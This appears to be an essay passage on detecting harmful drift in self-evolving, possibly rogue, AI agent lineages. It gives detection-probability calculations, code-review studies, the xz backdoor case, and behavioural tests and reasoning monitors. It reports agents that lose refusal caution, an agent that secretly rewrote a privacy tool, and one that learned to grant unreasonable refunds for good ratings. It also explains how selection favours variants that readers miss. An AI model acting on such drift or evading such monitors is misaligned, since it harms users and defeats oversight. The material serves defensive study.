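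When Mao and colleagues used only harmless tasks for learning, the rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This is compatible with the findings of Zhao and colleagues, who measured whether agents carried out harmful requests. Together, the results suggest that ordinary experience makes an agent more willing to do harm when asked, but rarely teaches it to do harm unprompted. This greater willingness leaves little for a reader to find, whereas an unsafe procedure is at least written down.

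All of these experiments had supervisors, and most selected for success at tasks, not for spreading. A rogue lineage might lose caution faster, because a copy that refused to break into the next computer would leave fewer descendants, so selection would act directly against refusals. This prediction comes from theory, and no published experiment has tested it on a population in the wild.

If the lineage also retrained its model, the inspector would have even less to read. Shao and colleagues found that models trained on data they had generated became less safe, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports a similar pattern across three model families. Their refusal rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% over 500 steps of self-evolution, with most of the loss in the first 200.

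### The chance of at least one detection

A harmful trait that spreads gives readers more than one chance to find it. The following calculation is hypothetical. Suppose that people read a share r of all variants, that a reader recognises the trait in a share s of the carriers they read, and that n variants carry it. If every reading is independent, the chance of at least one detection is

P = 1 − (1 − r × s)ⁿ

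With r = 5%, s = 50% and n = 20, this gives

P = 1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

With 100 carriers the chance rises to 92%, so it might seem that a successful harmful trait would soon give itself away.

But the carriers inherited the trait from the same ancestor, and perhaps in the same words. If one reader takes a sentence for a harmless formatting rule, the next reader may well do the same. In the extreme case, there is a 50% chance that every reader recognises the trait and a 50% chance that none does. A single reading still succeeds half the time on average, but the formula becomes

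P = s × [1 − (1 − r)ⁿ]

| Carriers | Independent readings | One blind spot shared by all readers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 32% |
| 100 | 92% | 50% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 50% |

The shared blind spot makes little difference with 20 carriers, but it limits how much reading more can help. Readers with different training, or a test that does not involve reading the text, could raise that limit, though ten copies of the same AI reviewer probably could not.

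A search can also miss an incident because it doesn't cover the records that contain it. After the break-ins of summer 2026, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search left out another set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access, and one of these contained a fourth incident. Reading the original 141,000 more carefully would not have revealed it. Anthropic found the missing set while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

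Captured agents could give a misleading picture of a rogue lineage if all the copies come from one branch. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports that losses of ability in self-evolving agents tended to be concentrated in a few lines of development, while average performance could still improve. If harmful traits are concentrated in a similar way, an inspector should collect copies from many places before reading any one of them closely.

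False alarms could also outnumber real detections. Suppose that the 20 carriers belong to a population of 10,000 variants and that readers wrongly flag 1% of the harmless ones. If they read 5% of the population, they would see 500 variants, including one carrier on average. They would raise about five false alarms, and if they recognise half of the carriers they read, only about one flag in eleven would be correct. Someone would still have to test each flagged variant to find out which flags were correct.

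Removing the variants that people recognise leaves a population that is harder to recognise. Suppose a trait exists in two equally common forms, and readers recognise the plain form half the time and the obscure form 5% of the time. In each round, they read 5% of the carriers and remove those they recognise. After 100 rounds, 8% of the plain carriers would remain, compared with 78% of the obscure ones, so the obscure form would make up 91% of the carriers. This would happen even if no agent tried to avoid detection. The removals would still reduce the total number of carriers, unless the survivors multiplied fast enough to replace them.

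### How often reviewers find planted flaws

The 50% recognition rate in the calculation is an assumption. In the studies of ordinary code review, inspectors who read slowly found more than half of the defects, but most of those defects were honest mistakes in programs whose purpose the inspectors knew.

Security flaws seem harder to find. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and on average they found about a third. More experienced developers were not reliably better. With a recognition rate of one third, the chance of detecting at least one of the 20 independent carriers falls from 40% to 29%.

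Detection also depends on what reviewers are looking for. In *Less is More*, Braz and colleagues (2022) had 150 people review code that contained vulnerabilities. Asking them to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect one, and a security checklist brought no significant further improvement. Someone who examines an agent from a suspected rogue lineage would already be looking for harm, so the results for reviewers asked to focus on security are the better guide.

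Both studies used familiar types of flaw in code of modest size. An evolved agent also has prompts, whose effects depend on the model, and there is no established list of the ways a prompt can be dangerous. Readers could therefore notice that an agent has lost its caution less often than they found flaws in these studies. They may detect an openly stated harmful aim more often, because an instruction to steal passwords is easier to recognise than a missing check on a web form.

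### How slow logins exposed the xz backdoor

In 2024, harmful code got past reviewers of xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. A contributor who had spent about two years earning the project's trust added a backdoor, a hidden way into computers that used the software, to two of its releases. Part of the harmful code was in files that looked like test data, which reviewers had little reason to read as a program.

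Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the xz backdoor while measuring the performance of other software. He noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual, and he traced the delay to xz. He reported the backdoor in March 2024, before the affected releases had reached most users.

Freund knew how long a login should take, so he could notice a problem without first suspecting the code. Side effects such as unexplained network traffic or a suddenly slow device might also expose a rogue agent. Zhou and Freeman expect that replicators on household devices could take days to double in number, so the devices' owners might have some time to notice. But such evidence would show only that an agent was present. To learn whether its descendants were becoming more dangerous, an inspector would need to compare their behaviour with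 that of earlier versions.

A person hid the xz backdoor on purpose, so accidental drift in evolved code might be easier to find. But xz had public source code, a record of changes and maintainers who could confirm what belonged there, and a rogue lineage would have none of these. The backdoor is also a single case, known because someone found it, so it can't be used to estimate how often such code goes unnoticed.

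### Comparing behaviour with the original agent

An inspector who has the model and a version of the original scaffold can give the original and evolved agents the same tasks in an isolated environment and compare what they do. This can reveal that the evolved agent has become less cautious, even if nobody understands the text that caused the change.

A small test can detect a large loss of safety. Shao and colleagues found that a coding agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after it had built up a memory of strategies from earlier tasks. By the formula for paired tests, ten or twenty requests would usually be enough to detect a change of that size.

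Smaller losses need more. Das and colleagues compared evolved and unevolved agents on 3,435 attempts each, including many versions of the same tasks. The evolved agents failed the safety check in 32.2% of attempts and the unevolved ones in 24.3%. Exactly one of the pair failed in 22% of cases, so the number of tasks needed to detect such a difference is about

N = 7.84 × (0.22 − 0.079²) / 0.079² ≈ 270

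Das and colleagues also report that the evolved agents failed 316 of 720 tests, while the unevolved ones failed none. That comparison exaggerates the typical difference, because they had searched for cases where the evolved agent failed and the original did not. These cases are useful as test tasks, but they do not show how common such failures are.

People seem to agree fairly well about harm when they can see what an agent did. Three annotators labelled 450 recorded runs for Mao and colleagues, and any two of them agreed about 94% of the time. Choosing tasks that reveal the harm is harder. An agent that is careful with requests for malicious code may still be careless with medical records, so a good result on one set of tasks is weak evidence about the other.

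Reading an agent's written reasoning while it works can help a reader recognise harmful drift. Das and colleagues built a monitor that caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those from changed tools. In one case, an agent had rewritten a tool so that it removed private details only on request, instead of by default. The agent's reasoning can look harmless when it calls such a tool, but a programmer who read the tool's code would have a good chance of noticing the change. The monitor had also learned from labelled examples of the same kind of task, and someone inspecting a rogue lineage would first have to create such examples.

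A test result may not stay valid for long. In one simulation, Shao and colleagues ran a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. A copy captured at round 50 would have passed the test, and reading its memory would not have revealed the problem, because the refund had not happened yet.
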